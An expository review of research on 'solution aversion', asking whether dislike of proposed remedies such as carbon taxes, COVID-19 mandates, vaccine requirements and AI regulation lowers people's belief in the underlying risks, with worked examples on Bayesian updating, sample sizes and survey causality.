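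The effect was also limited to participants' opinions of the article. When asked separately whether temperatures are rising, whether people are the cause and how serious the risks are, the two cultural groups were divided by a gap that did not differ significantly between the three stories. People change their opinion of one unfamiliar study more readily than a belief they have held for years.

In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, Skuce (2015) objected that the geoengineering story was misinformation. It presented geoengineering as a way to spare consumers and businesses the heavy cost of regulation and didn't mention that the technology might not work. Real proposals are less attractive because removing carbon dioxide from the air is expensive and reflecting sunlight would need an international agreement about who controls the temperature. Skuce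 suspects that hierarchical individualists would have liked geoengineering much less if they had known it might involve taxes and something close to world government. A poll that Skuce cites is consistent with this, since most people who denied that the planet was warming thought that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good.

This is a good objection to using the result as a guide to honest communication, but a weaker one to using it as a test of the theory. A test of whether an appealing remedy makes evidence more believable needs a remedy that participants find appealing, even if it is exaggerated. Skuce also notes that the error bars on the graph overlap considerably. Overlapping error bars do not by themselves rule out a real difference, and the researchers' statistical test found one, but the overlap is a fair sign that the difference was small.

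Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, came closer to what Skuce wanted by giving a nationally representative sample in Britain a brief introduction to sunlight reflection. The introduction had no effect on most people's trust in climate science, but it raised trust among political conservatives who had first answered a question about paying taxes on polluting energy. Perhaps the question reminded them of a remedy they disliked, and the introduction then offered them another. Fairbrother calls this partial support for the view that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike state regulation. "Partial" seems right, because an effect that appears in only one political group, and only with the questions in one order, could easily be due to chance.

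Geoengineering is useful in these experiments because neither American party has adopted it. Koski and Manson (2026), in *Not Yet Partisan*, surveyed 3,210 American adults and found that cultural values explained attitudes to sunlight reflection, while party did not. A participant who became more accepting of the evidence after reading about geoengineering was therefore probably not following a Republican position on it. By contrast, Republican politicians had opposed carbon taxes for years by 2014, so a Republican participant in Campbell and Kay's experiment might have taken the mention of one as a sign that the whole text came from the other side.

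### Could unbiased readers react the same way?

Campbell and Kay, like Kahan and colleagues, attribute their results to motivated reasoning. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that much of the evidence for this explanation is ambiguous. Two people who want only an accurate answer can read the same report and disagree more afterward, because they started with different beliefs or trust the source to different degrees.

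Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, shows how. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a belief of 50% is odds of 1 and a belief of 80% is odds of 4:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if the claim is false)

The odds before the report express the reader's prior belief. The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the report counts as evidence, which depends on how much the reader trusts the scientists. A reader who thinks scientists would publish an alarming estimate only if it were true will give the ratio a high value. If the reader thinks they would publish it whether or not it were true, the ratio is 1 and the report does not change the odds.

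Suppose four people read that the world will warm by 3.2 degrees this century.

| Reader | Belief before | Chance of the report if the claim is true | Chance of the report if it is false | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has an open mind and trusts the scientists | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Bob trusts them equally but starts out doubtful | 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Carol has an open mind but thinks they always predict disaster | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
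| Dan thinks they exaggerate most when their evidence is weak | 50% | 40% | 80% | 33% |

Ann and Bob give the report the same weight and both become more confident, yet the gap between them grows from 40 points to 49. Ann and Dan start with the same confidence and move in opposite directions. None of the four wants the claim to be true or false. Their trust may be misplaced, and Dan's suspicion of climate scientists poorly reflects how they work, but a mistaken belief about a source is different from a motive. If Ann and Carol were a Democrat and a Republican in an experiment, a researcher who saw only their answers might well report motivated reasoning.

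This formula has no term for how much the reader would dislike paying a carbon tax. If solution aversion changes the belief, it must do so by distorting one of the existing terms, most plausibly the likelihood ratio. A reader who dislikes the remedy looks harder for faults in the report and decides that scientists might well have published it even if it were false. Dislike could also lower the prior, if it prompts the reader to recall old reasons to doubt.

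The central experiment's figures give an idea of how large the distortion would have to be. They are shares of a group, but if they were one Republican's degree of belief, moving from 22% to 55% would multiply the odds by about 4.3. A reader who ignored the report when it came with a tax would have to treat the same report, when it came with green technology, as more than four times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false.

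Random assignment rules out the explanations in the table. Chance decided which Republicans read about regulation and which read about technology, so the two groups should have had about the same priors and initial trust in climate scientists. People like Bob, Carol and Dan would have been equally common in both. Unless the 33-point difference arose by chance, it must come from what the participants read.

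The remedy's effect on belief need not come from a motive. The researchers chose the remedy at random, but participants did not know this and could infer something about the source from the remedy. For example, a Republican might initially give the prediction a 30% chance of being true, and think that a neutral scientist would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, the report raises this reader's belief to 63%. If the report also recommends a carbon tax, the reader may conclude that it comes from campaigners, who would make the prediction 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Under the same rule, belief then rises only to 36%.

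The experiment shows that the remedy matters, but not why. A better design would give the finding and the remedy to different speakers, or tell participants that a coin toss had decided which remedy they would read about. It would also ask how much they trusted the source, since a reader whose trust had not changed could hardly be reasoning in the way just described. Kahan and colleagues did use different speakers. The article their participants read came from researchers at one university, who had no connection with the scientists proposing the remedy. The academy's call for emission limits therefore gave readers little reason to suspect the researchers, though it may have affected how much they valued the academy's endorsement of the article. The effect still appeared, but it was modest.

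Researchers can also avoid the problem by asking questions where priors and trust should play no part. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not any of them is true. In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), participants judged whether arguments were valid, and both political ideology and environmentalism affected their answers. Distrust of a source cannot explain this, because no source is involved. But the errors persisted even when the researchers offered money for correct answers. People who were bending logic to protect a cherished view might be expected to stop when paid to. The persistence fits at least as well with an ordinary mental shortcut, in which people take a conclusion they already believe as a sign that the argument for it is sound, even if they have no wish for a particular answer.

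### Replications and small samples

Most later attempts to persuade conservatives have changed something other than the proposed solution. Zhou (2016) gave 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents a paragraph that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters. The paragraph was attributed to either a Republican or a Democratic former congressman. No version persuaded the readers, who became more opposed to government action, less willing to act themselves and more certain of their opinions than a control group. These effects were two to three times as large among people with a strong interest in politics.

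Zhou's result is strong evidence against the idea that conservative language will make climate policy popular with conservatives, but it is little evidence against solution aversion. Although one of the paragraphs appealed to free markets, every paragraph ended with a call for public action, so readers who disliked government action on climate were still asked to support action. Zhou also measured support for action, not belief in the science, so the result provides little evidence about whether a different policy would make the science more believable.

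Other experiments on framing, which change the themes or values a message uses to present an issue, have also had disappointing results. McCright and colleagues (2016) tried four positive ways of presenting climate action and found little or no effect on people's beliefs about climate change, while a message denying climate change did have an effect. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, reports that a 2026 replication of another well-known experiment also failed. The original experiment had presented environmental appeals in terms of patriotism and other conservative values, but the repeat studies found that such appeals did not narrow the divide between liberals and conservatives. None of these studies replaced an unwelcome remedy with a welcome one, so they are not failed replications of Campbell and Kay. They do make Campbell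 and Kay's 33-point effect look surprising, because short texts about climate change rarely change people's views that much.

In an experiment that did change the remedy, Graham Dixon of Ohio State University and colleagues found in 2017 that conservatives became more accepting of climate change after reading about possible free-market solutions. Dixon explained the finding on a podcast of the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington. Together with the evidence from Britain, this makes it more likely that Campbell and Kay found a real effect, though its size remains uncertain.

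Their own samples were too small to settle that. If an experiment with 120 participants had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats and split each party evenly between two remedies, each group would include 30 Republicans. The difference between 22% and 55% would then have a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. With 188 participants, the margin would still be 18 or 19 points. The claim that Republicans react more than Democrats is less certain, because it compares two differences, each with its own margin of error. In the smaller experiment, the combined margin would be roughly 33 points, as large as the effect among Republicans.

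Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If the true difference were 15 points, an experiment with 30 Republicans in each group would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and only when chance raised the observed difference to around 23 points or more. Journals prefer positive results, so readers are more likely to hear about the experiments that overestimate the effect. Three experiments with results in the same direction, including one with the political sides reversed, are better evidence than one, but Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

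The rise from 22% to 55% among Campbell and Kay's Republicans corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations in their beliefs, if those beliefs follow a bell curve. Hierarchical individualists in Kahan and colleagues' geoengineering experiment shifted by 0.17 standard deviations. The two numbers are not strictly comparable. Kahan and colleagues counted anyone in the upper half of both scales as a hierarchical individualist, which includes many people with mild views, and they asked about the quality of a study, while Campbell and Kay asked about future temperatures. But a shift of 0.17 would raise acceptance among Campbell and Kay's Republicans from 22% to about 27%, and a researcher would need about 1,000 Republicans in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

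## Public health: findings that arrive with mandates

In 2020 American governments responded to COVID-19 by closing businesses, limiting gatherings and ordering people to wear masks. If people doubt a danger because they dislike the government's remedy, conservatives had a motive to doubt this one. Psychologists might otherwise have expected conservatives to worry more than liberals. *Why Conservatives and Liberals Are Not Experiencing the Same Pandemic* (Conway, 2020) cites decades of research linking conservatism with sensitivity to threats. But by April 2020 liberals were very concerned about the virus and conservatives much less so.

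### Why conservatives worried less about COVID-19

Conway, Woodard and colleagues (2021), in *Why are conservatives less concerned about the coronavirus (COVID-19) than liberals?*, compared three explanations. Conservatives' political beliefs about the pandemic, such as opposition to government restrictions, might have given them a reason to play down the danger. They might have been less directly affected by the outbreak than liberals were. Or they might have heard and trusted different messages about it. In each of four studies, run over almost ten months with more than 3,000 participants in total, political beliefs accounted for more of conservatives' lack of concern than experience or partisan messages did.

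This result comes from mediation analysis, which divides the link between two variables into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not. In an invented example, each step towards the conservative end of a scale goes with a 0.5-point drop in concern about the virus and a 0.6-point rise in opposition to restrictions. Among equally conservative people, each extra point of opposition goes with a 0.5-point drop in concern. The part of the link that runs through opposition is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 60% of the total. If the same calculation for personal experience gave only 0.05, opposition to restrictions would look like the better explanation.

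As with the climate surveys, lack of concern could also lead people to oppose restrictions, since someone who thinks the virus is mild will see little point in closing restaurants. Four studies with the same result make the pattern more reliable, but they don't establish which attitude causes the other. The comparison may also have favored opposition to restrictions over experience with the virus as an explanation. Opposition and lack of concern are both opinions about the pandemic, and people tend to keep their opinions consistent, whereas catching the virus is an event. And if party leaders persuaded conservatives to oppose the restrictions, some of the leaders' influence would appear in the analysis as political belief.

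*Not My Pandemic* reports a September 2020 experiment that avoided the problem of causal direction by randomly assigning which remedy people heard about. The 438 American participants, 206 of them Republicans or Republican-leaning, each watched one of two 60-second videos. One stressed strict government policies against the virus and the other stressed market competition. Both ended with the same expert projections of 280,000 American deaths by the end of the year if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own estimates for both cases.

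Conservatives expected more deaths after the market video than after the government video, while liberals' estimates did not differ significantly. Solution aversion predicts this pattern, and the experiment had perhaps three times as many Republicans in each group as Campbell and Kay's climate experiment. But the effect of ideology appeared only in estimates for a public that followed the guidelines, and a similar effect among strong supporters of free markets appeared only in estimates for a public that ignored them. A robust effect should appear in both sets of estimates. The experiment also had no group that saw the projections without a remedy, and the researchers excluded more than a quarter of recruits because they did not finish or failed attention checks.

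Ellie Kyung, Manoj Thomas and Aradhna Krishna conducted two surveys in late March and early April 2020. Conservatives gave lower estimates than liberals of the risk to the country but higher estimates of their own risk of dying from COVID-19, according to Tuck School of Business' *Is COVID-19 Scary?*. A general failure to take the disease seriously would have lowered both estimates. Governments justify restrictions by the national danger, so a person who disliked restrictions would have more reason to doubt the national figure than the personal one. But politicians and news programmes also talked mostly about the national figure, so the result fits equally well with conservatives believing what their own side said about it.

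### Leaders, media and other countries

*Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a study of 6,383 American adults in which party affiliation was a stronger predictor of how threatening they found the virus than job or wage loss was. Behaviour followed a similar pattern. According to *Politicization of COVID-19 health-protective behaviors in the United States*, location data from 15 million smartphones suggested that people in counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 were 14% less likely to practise social distancing. However, staying at home is a poor measure of belief, because a person can accept that a virus is dangerous and still go out.

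The same work found that American conservatives saw less risk in COVID-19 over time, and that the link between conservatism and low concern was stronger in the United States than internationally. Many other countries also imposed lockdowns, so restrictions alone cannot easily explain why American conservatives stood out. The researchers attribute the difference to American politicians and media turning the virus into a party issue. American conservatives may also dislike government more than conservatives elsewhere do, and so react more strongly to the same restrictions, but that dislike would have existed already in March 2020 and does not readily explain why the gap grew.

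*Conservative Media Use and COVID-19 Related Behavior* reviews research that attributes more influence to party leaders. Residents of counties that had voted for Trump were less likely to follow stay-at-home orders, and the difference widened over time. The review links this behaviour to support for Trump and to changes in what he said about the pandemic.

Samore, Fessler and colleagues (2021), in *Of pathogens and party lines*, found that socially conservative Democrats took more precautions than liberal Democrats, as older research on threat would predict, but that socially conservative Republicans took no more than other Republicans. According to UCLA Health's *Conservatives' sensitivity to pandemic threat suppressed by distrust of science, media*, conservatives took more precautions than progressives if they trusted scientists and the media reports that advised caution. This seems to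 conflict with Conway and colleagues, who found that partisan messages played only a weak role, but they asked how worried people were, while Samore and colleagues asked what people did about it.

Republican leaders both criticised the restrictions and played down the virus, so conservatives faced unwelcome restrictions and heard their party's message at the same time. Studies of one pandemic cannot fully separate the effects of the two. A comparison of two similar vaccines separates them somewhat better.

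### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

The human papillomavirus (HPV) and the hepatitis B virus both spread through sex and can cause cancer, HPV mainly of the cervix and hepatitis B of the liver. Vaccines prevent both infections, and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended both vaccines for young people. Most states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school with hardly any dispute. But when dozens of state legislatures considered requiring the HPV vaccine after 2006, all but one rejected it. This difference suggests that a government mandate is not enough to make people doubt a vaccine.

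Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, blame the way Merck introduced its vaccine, the first for HPV. Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration for accelerated approval. Only women faced a risk serious enough to justify that, so regulators initially approved the vaccine for females alone, and the CDC recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12. Magazine writers then asked whether a vaccine for young girls against a sexually transmitted disease would encourage promiscuity.

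Merck also paid for a campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine, working through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also promised large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who issued an order requiring the vaccine for school. After reporters uncovered the money, the Texas legislature overturned the order and Merck ended its campaign. Some critics suspect Merck was rushing to dominate the market before a rival vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline arrived. If Merck had waited, regulators would probably have approved the vaccine for both sexes within about three years, as they did in 2009.

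Public health boards had added the hepatitis B vaccine to the list of vaccines required for school without a vote in the legislature, as they usually do. Interest groups had little to gain from fighting over it, and most parents heard about it from a pediatrician they had chosen themselves. With the HPV vaccine, according to Kahan and Landrum, parents instead learned from the news that people like them were on one side and people unlike them were on the other. Parents then judged their pediatrician by which side the advice seemed to support.

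An experiment published in 2010 by Kahan and others supports this account. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual autonomy tended to think that the HPV vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits, while egalitarians tended to think the reverse. Balanced scientific information widened their disagreement. The researchers also attributed arguments about the vaccine to fictional public health experts with recognisable values. When each side's usual position came from an expert who seemed to share that side's values, disagreement grew. When the experts swapped positions, so that people heard the opposing argument from the expert who seemed to share their values, the disagreement disappeared.

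The historical comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The CDC has recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for newborns since 1991, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025), but Kahan and Landrum date its approval to the late 1990s, only a few years before the HPV dispute. The parties moved further apart between 1991 and 2006, so a quiet route that worked in 1991 might not have worked in 2006. Kahan and Landrum also note that over 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine while legislators were fighting over HPV. That shows that parents complied, but not necessarily that they trusted the vaccine, since many schools required it.

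The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines also differ in ways unrelated to Merck. Doctors now give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, so nobody has to discuss the patient's sexual activity. In a 2025 survey of more than 2,700 parents by the health research organisation KFF (2025) and the Washington Post, one Republican parent who did not plan to get the HPV vaccine for a teenage son and daughter said that people catch the virus through "unwise behavior". A politically independent parent objected that the vaccine tells children that adults expect them to be "sexually immoral". Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, accepts that clashing views about gender, premarital sex and parental authority are part of the explanation, but argues that they cannot be all of it because the hepatitis B vaccine also protects against a sexually transmitted disease.

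If the boards attracted as little attention as Kahan and Landrum say, many parents may not have thought of hepatitis B vaccination as government regulation, so their acceptance of it is only weak evidence against solution aversion. There is also some evidence that the mandate was what mattered for HPV. Religious conservative groups had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as legislatures did not require it. But these groups could object to a mandate without claiming that the vaccine was dangerous.

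Dropping the mandates did not end the HPV dispute. Few states ever required the vaccine, yet 76% of Democratic parents and 51% of Republican parents with a child aged nine or older told KFF in 2025 that the child had received it or would. The parties now disagree about the hepatitis B vaccine too. In January 2026, 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident that it is safe for children, according to KFF (2026). Annenberg found a similar gap two months earlier, when 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said they would be likely to recommend it for a newborn in their household. These polls do not show when the gap opened. But most schools had required the vaccine for years without a public fight, and federal health officials began to question it in 2025, so the officials are more likely than the mandates to have caused any recent change.

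### Regulated risks that did not divide the parties

The measles vaccine requirement is a better counterexample than the hepatitis B one because nearly every parent knows about it. Every state requires the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) for public school. Yet in 2016, 91% of Republicans said the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks and 79% supported the requirement, according to the Pew Research Center report *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pula, 2025). Governments also inspect meat, test drinking water and restrict the sale of medicines, and neither party has adopted the view that salmonella or lead is harmless.

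The size of the current partisan gap on each vaccine doesn't match how heavily it is regulated either. Schools everywhere require the MMR and polio vaccines, yet the parties agree on these most, and at least eight in ten people in each party told KFF in January that they are safe for children. About 80% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said the same of the flu vaccine, which is optional for most people. For the COVID-19 vaccine, the figures were 79% and 28%. The regulation explanation fits COVID-19 fairly well, because governments and employers had recently ordered adults to get vaccinated, but it doesn't fit flu. The partisan gap in yearly flu vaccination widened from 6 points to 15 between 2020 and 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Fewer than half in U.S. rate COVID-19 vaccines as having high health*.

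Republicans sometimes want the government to do more about a health risk. In a February 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats thought it was a good idea for the federal government to discourage unhealthy eating (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2026). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, has made food one of his main causes. Evidently, some people can propose government action without repelling Republicans.

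Researchers who want to explain polarisation naturally study the issues that polarised, so they can easily miss such cases. Suppose governments regulate 200 health risks and 10 of them divide the parties. A researcher who looks only at those 10 will find that all of them are regulated and may conclude that regulation causes the division. But the other 190 are regulated too, so only 5% of regulated risks divide the parties. Kahan and Landrum likewise argue for comparing failures of science communication with successes.

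The 190 regulated risks that did not divide the parties show that regulation alone is not enough to make a party reject evidence, but it could still have an effect. To measure that effect, the researcher would also need risks that governments do not regulate. If only 2 out of 200 of those divided the parties, regulation would raise the chance of division from 1% to 5%, making it an important cause even though most regulated risks would not divide the parties. Nobody has a list of risks complete enough to do this calculation with real data, and governments may regulate the most alarming risks, which people would argue about anyway. Experiments such as Campbell and Kay's avoid part of the problem by assigning the remedy at random, but most of them also involved a subject that was already divisive. Campbell and Kay's study of air pollution is a partial exception.

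A proposal for federal AI rules therefore won't necessarily make Republicans doubt a reported incident. The HPV case suggests that who makes the proposal and how public the fight over it is matter more. Like the HPV mandates, which went through state legislatures rather than quiet health boards, the AI Kill Switch Act will go through a legislature, but it has a sponsor from each party.

### Did opposition to mandates come before doubts about safety?

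Republicans have become much less enthusiastic about childhood vaccination in general. In Gallup's October 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Democrats and 27% of Republicans called it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children, according to WWNR Radio's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* (2026). In 2001 the figures were 66% and 62%. The parties also disagree about the facts. Truthout's *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, But Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (2026) reports that 29% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats in the same poll believed vaccines are linked to autism, a claim that research has refuted. Only 61% of Republicans, compared with 93% of Democrats, rejected the idea that vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent.

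If dislike of vaccine mandates leads people to doubt that vaccines are safe, opposition to mandates should have appeared before those doubts. Pew asked about both in four surveys on the MMR vaccine.

| Answer about the MMR vaccine | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools should require it: Republicans | 79% | 79% | 57% | 52% |
| Schools should require it: Democrats | 83% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
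| Schools should require it: all adults | 82% | 82% | 70% | 69% |
| Benefits outweigh risks: all adults | 88% | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| Health benefits are high: all adults | 73% | 78% | 72% | 70% |
| Risk of side effects is low: all adults | 66% | 69% | 64% | 61% |

Between 2019 and 2023, Republican support for the vaccine requirement fell by 22 points, which pulled national support down by 12. Over the same years, the share of Americans who thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks did not change. If Republicans had changed their minds about the vaccine as much as they had about the requirement, that share would almost certainly have fallen. By 2025 it had fallen, and only 78% of Republicans, compared with 92% of Democrats, still thought the benefits were greater.

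On this evidence, opposition to the requirement came before most of the doubt about the vaccine, although answers to more detailed questions make the order slightly less clear. The share of adults who rated the vaccine's benefits as high fell by 6 points between 2019 and 2023, and the share who rated the risk of side effects as low fell by 5. Some people may have begun to trust the vaccine less while still thinking it worthwhile. However, both shares had risen before the pandemic, and in 2023 they were only a point or two below their 2016 levels.

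Many people who oppose vaccine mandates don't dispute that vaccines are safe. In a March 2025 poll of 2,509 adults by Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 21% opposed school vaccine requirements, and more of them cited parental choice than safety as a major reason, according to Rodriguez in *Vaccine support isn't as controversial as it seems*. Only 9% of all respondents doubted that routine childhood vaccines are safe, so even if all of them opposed the requirements, more than half of the opponents did not doubt the vaccines' safety. Ted Stone, a Republican voter in Georgia, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the MMR vaccine is important, but said, "I do not support vaccine mandates totally".

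COVID-19 probably started the change. In a 2023 Pew survey, 67% of American adults who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine said that feeling angry when vaccination is required described them very well. Yet 74% of the same group still said the benefits of the older MMR vaccine outweigh its risks.

The order of events fits a slow form of solution aversion, in which people first resent the requirement and then find reasons to doubt the vaccine. But separate surveys cannot show that the people who turned against mandates in 2021 or 2022 were the ones who doubted the vaccine in 2025. Party leaders also changed their message in between. Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, became health secretary in 2025. In February 2026, 72% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats had a favourable view of him.

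In 2026 public doubts about vaccines grew even as the federal government eased its recommendations. In January the CDC cut the number of diseases for which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11, and in August Trump signed an order calling for the same reduction. Yet the share of Americans who believed that MMR vaccines are safe for children fell from 84% in February to 76% in September, according to two Reuters/Ipsos polls. The Straits Times' *Trust in measles vaccines falls in US, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026) reports that the decline since 2020 was steepest among Republicans. State school requirements were still in force, but government pressure had not increased by nearly enough for dislike of it to explain the fall between February and September. By September Kennedy was repeating a false claim about what the MMR vaccine contains and questioning whether measles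 had contributed to deaths in Pennsylvania.

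## Does dislike of regulation lower belief in AI risk?

Belief in a danger and support for rules against it usually go together. People who think AI is dangerous have a reason to want rules for it. Solution aversion is the reverse effect, in which people doubt the danger because they dislike the rules, and it is much harder to observe.

Searches have found no published experiment that pairs the same AI risk finding with different policies and measures whether people believe the finding. The evidence comes from surveys, tests of persuasive messages and focus groups. Most of it suggests that dislike of regulation does not have a large effect on belief in AI risk, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

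### Why surveys leave the direction open

Suppose survey respondents rate how risky AI is and how strongly the government should regulate it, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.4. (A correlation of 0 means the ratings have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means each predicts the other perfectly.) If both ratings are measured in standard deviations, at least three explanations fit this result exactly.

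| Account | What determines perceived risk | What determines support for rules | Resulting correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the risk raises support | Other causes only | 0.4 × perceived risk + other causes | 0.4 |
| Dislike of rules lowers belief | 0.4 × support for rules + other causes | Other causes only | 0.4 |
| Unease about technology raises both | 0.8 × unease + other causes | 0.5 × unease + other causes | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

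Surveying more people would measure the 0.4 correlation more precisely but wouldn't help decide between the explanations. Researchers can test whether unease about technology is responsible by measuring it and comparing people who are equally uneasy. If the correlation remains, they still won't know whether belief in AI risk affects support for regulation, the reverse, or both.

Some researchers let a computer look for the arrangement of causes that best fits a survey. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, did this with the answers of 1,506 people in Germany, collected by telephone in June 2023. Their method, a Bayesian network, draws arrows between variables and scores each drawing by how well it accounts for the answers, with a penalty for complexity. For two answers considered on their own, the direction of the arrow makes no difference to the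 score, because

P(risk) × P(rules given risk) = P(rules) × P(risk given rules).

Both sides equal the probability of getting the two answers together. With more variables, the data can sometimes settle the direction of an arrow, but Cremaschi and colleagues also fixed some directions in advance, allowing no arrow from opinions about AI to voting intention. Their network therefore shows political orientation influencing support for AI rules, and it could not have shown the opposite. The restriction was reasonable in 2023, when probably few Germans chose a party because of AI. It would be riskier in the United States after the 2026 midterms, in which opposition to data centres helped the Democrats.

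A survey gives better evidence of the direction of causation when it measures something people believed before they had opinions about AI. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues measured individualism before their questionnaire mentioned AI. They ran the survey in 2021, when few Americans can have changed their minds about the proper role of government because of AI. If individualists saw AI differently from other people, their values probably came before their views on AI.

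Even then, dislike of rules would be only one possible link. An individualist may think well of AI because they admire the entrepreneurs who build it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that models with the arrows in other directions would fit their data equally well. They support the directions they chose mainly with theoretical argument.

### Individualists and conservatives in 2021

The survey asked 3,524 American adults in May 2021 whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government". The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions. In this model, personal characteristics, political orientation and four cultural values (individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology) influence how much benefit people see in AI. All of these factors,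 including perceived benefit, influence support for regulation.

Individualists expected more personal benefit from AI than others did. Solution aversion predicts something like this, since people who want the government to stay out of AI have a reason to think well of the technology. But individualists tend to favour new technologies in general, so they may not need a special motive to favour AI. The survey also measured expected benefit rather than perceived danger, and people can expect to gain from AI while still thinking it dangerous.

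Conservatives fit the theory less well. They were less supportive of government regulation than liberals, but they also saw less benefit in AI and were less willing to see it used. If opposition to regulation made people think well of AI, conservatives should have seen more benefit in it than liberals did.

Expectations about AI had little to do with opinions about regulating it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' full model explained 20.1% of the variation in support for government regulation. It still explained 19.0% when they removed the links from perceived benefit to support, but only 8.4% when they instead removed all the links from the four cultural values. If expectations strongly influenced support, or support strongly influenced expectations, the two would normally be more closely related than this. Such an influence could still go undetected if the cultural values captured people's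 dislike of regulation so completely that the whole effect was attributed to them.

The public also supported "careful management" more than it supported government regulation. Some people evidently wanted AI to be controlled, but not by the government. They have a motive to deny that the risk calls for government action, but no motive to deny that AI is risky.

In the first study of *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021), 400 online workers read a short introduction to AI and then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it would be to rely on AI for medical diagnosis and for driverless cars. More socially conservative participants saw more risk in both. After controlling for education, income, age and gender, a participant one standard deviation more conservative than another rated the risk 0.14 standard deviations higher for medical AI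 and 0.22 higher for driverless cars. For AI in general the difference was 0.08, which could be due to chance.

These relationships are weak. Social conservatism alone explained about 2% of the variation in perceived risk for medical AI and 5% for driverless cars. But conservatives saw slightly more risk, whereas solution aversion predicts that they would see less. Castelo and Ward attribute this to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threats. Because of that trait, psychologists had also expected conservatives to be more worried about COVID-19 than they turned out to be.

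The study is limited evidence against solution aversion because it focused on social conservatism, which concerns tradition and stability. Dislike of business regulation belongs more to economic conservatism. The introduction that participants read also proposed no rules, though it warned about lost jobs and about AI that might one day manipulate or hurt people. The study therefore shows that conservatives had no general tendency to dismiss AI risk when nobody was asking them to accept regulation.

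Both surveys are from 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues introduced AI to participants as software that identifies people in photographs, diagnoses skin cancer and blocks spam. Federal rules for AI were a remote prospect, so people who disliked regulation had little reason to feel threatened by news of AI's dangers. By 2026 Congress was considering kill switches, and in national polls Republicans had gone from slightly more worried than Democrats to slightly less worried. Solution aversion could have begun between 2021 and 2026, as the rules became more likely, but the 2021 surveys can't show whether it did.

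### Ideology and perceived risk in late 2025

A newer survey seems to contradict the older one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who saw AI as a risk were more supportive of regulating it than people who saw it as an opportunity. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference. In the 2021 survey, by contrast, political orientation and individualism mattered more than what people expected from AI.

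The results may conflict partly because the surveys asked different questions. The 2021 survey asked about benefit, while the 2025 survey asked people to place AI on a scale from opportunity to risk. Seeing AI as dangerous is a more obvious reason to want rules than seeing little benefit in it. The 2025 survey also combined seven countries, where left and right mean different things. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by opinions on income equality, public or private ownership, and how much responsibility the government should take. These opinions are close to the attitudes that matter for solution aversion, but China has no equivalent of American party politics.

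The lack of an effect from ideology is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the analysis compared people who perceived the same amount of risk. For example, if each step to the right lowers perceived risk by 0.2 points, and each point of perceived risk raises support for regulation by 0.5 points, then each step lowers support by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points, entirely by lowering perceived risk, as solution aversion predicts. An analysis that holds perceived risk constant would show no effect of ideology.

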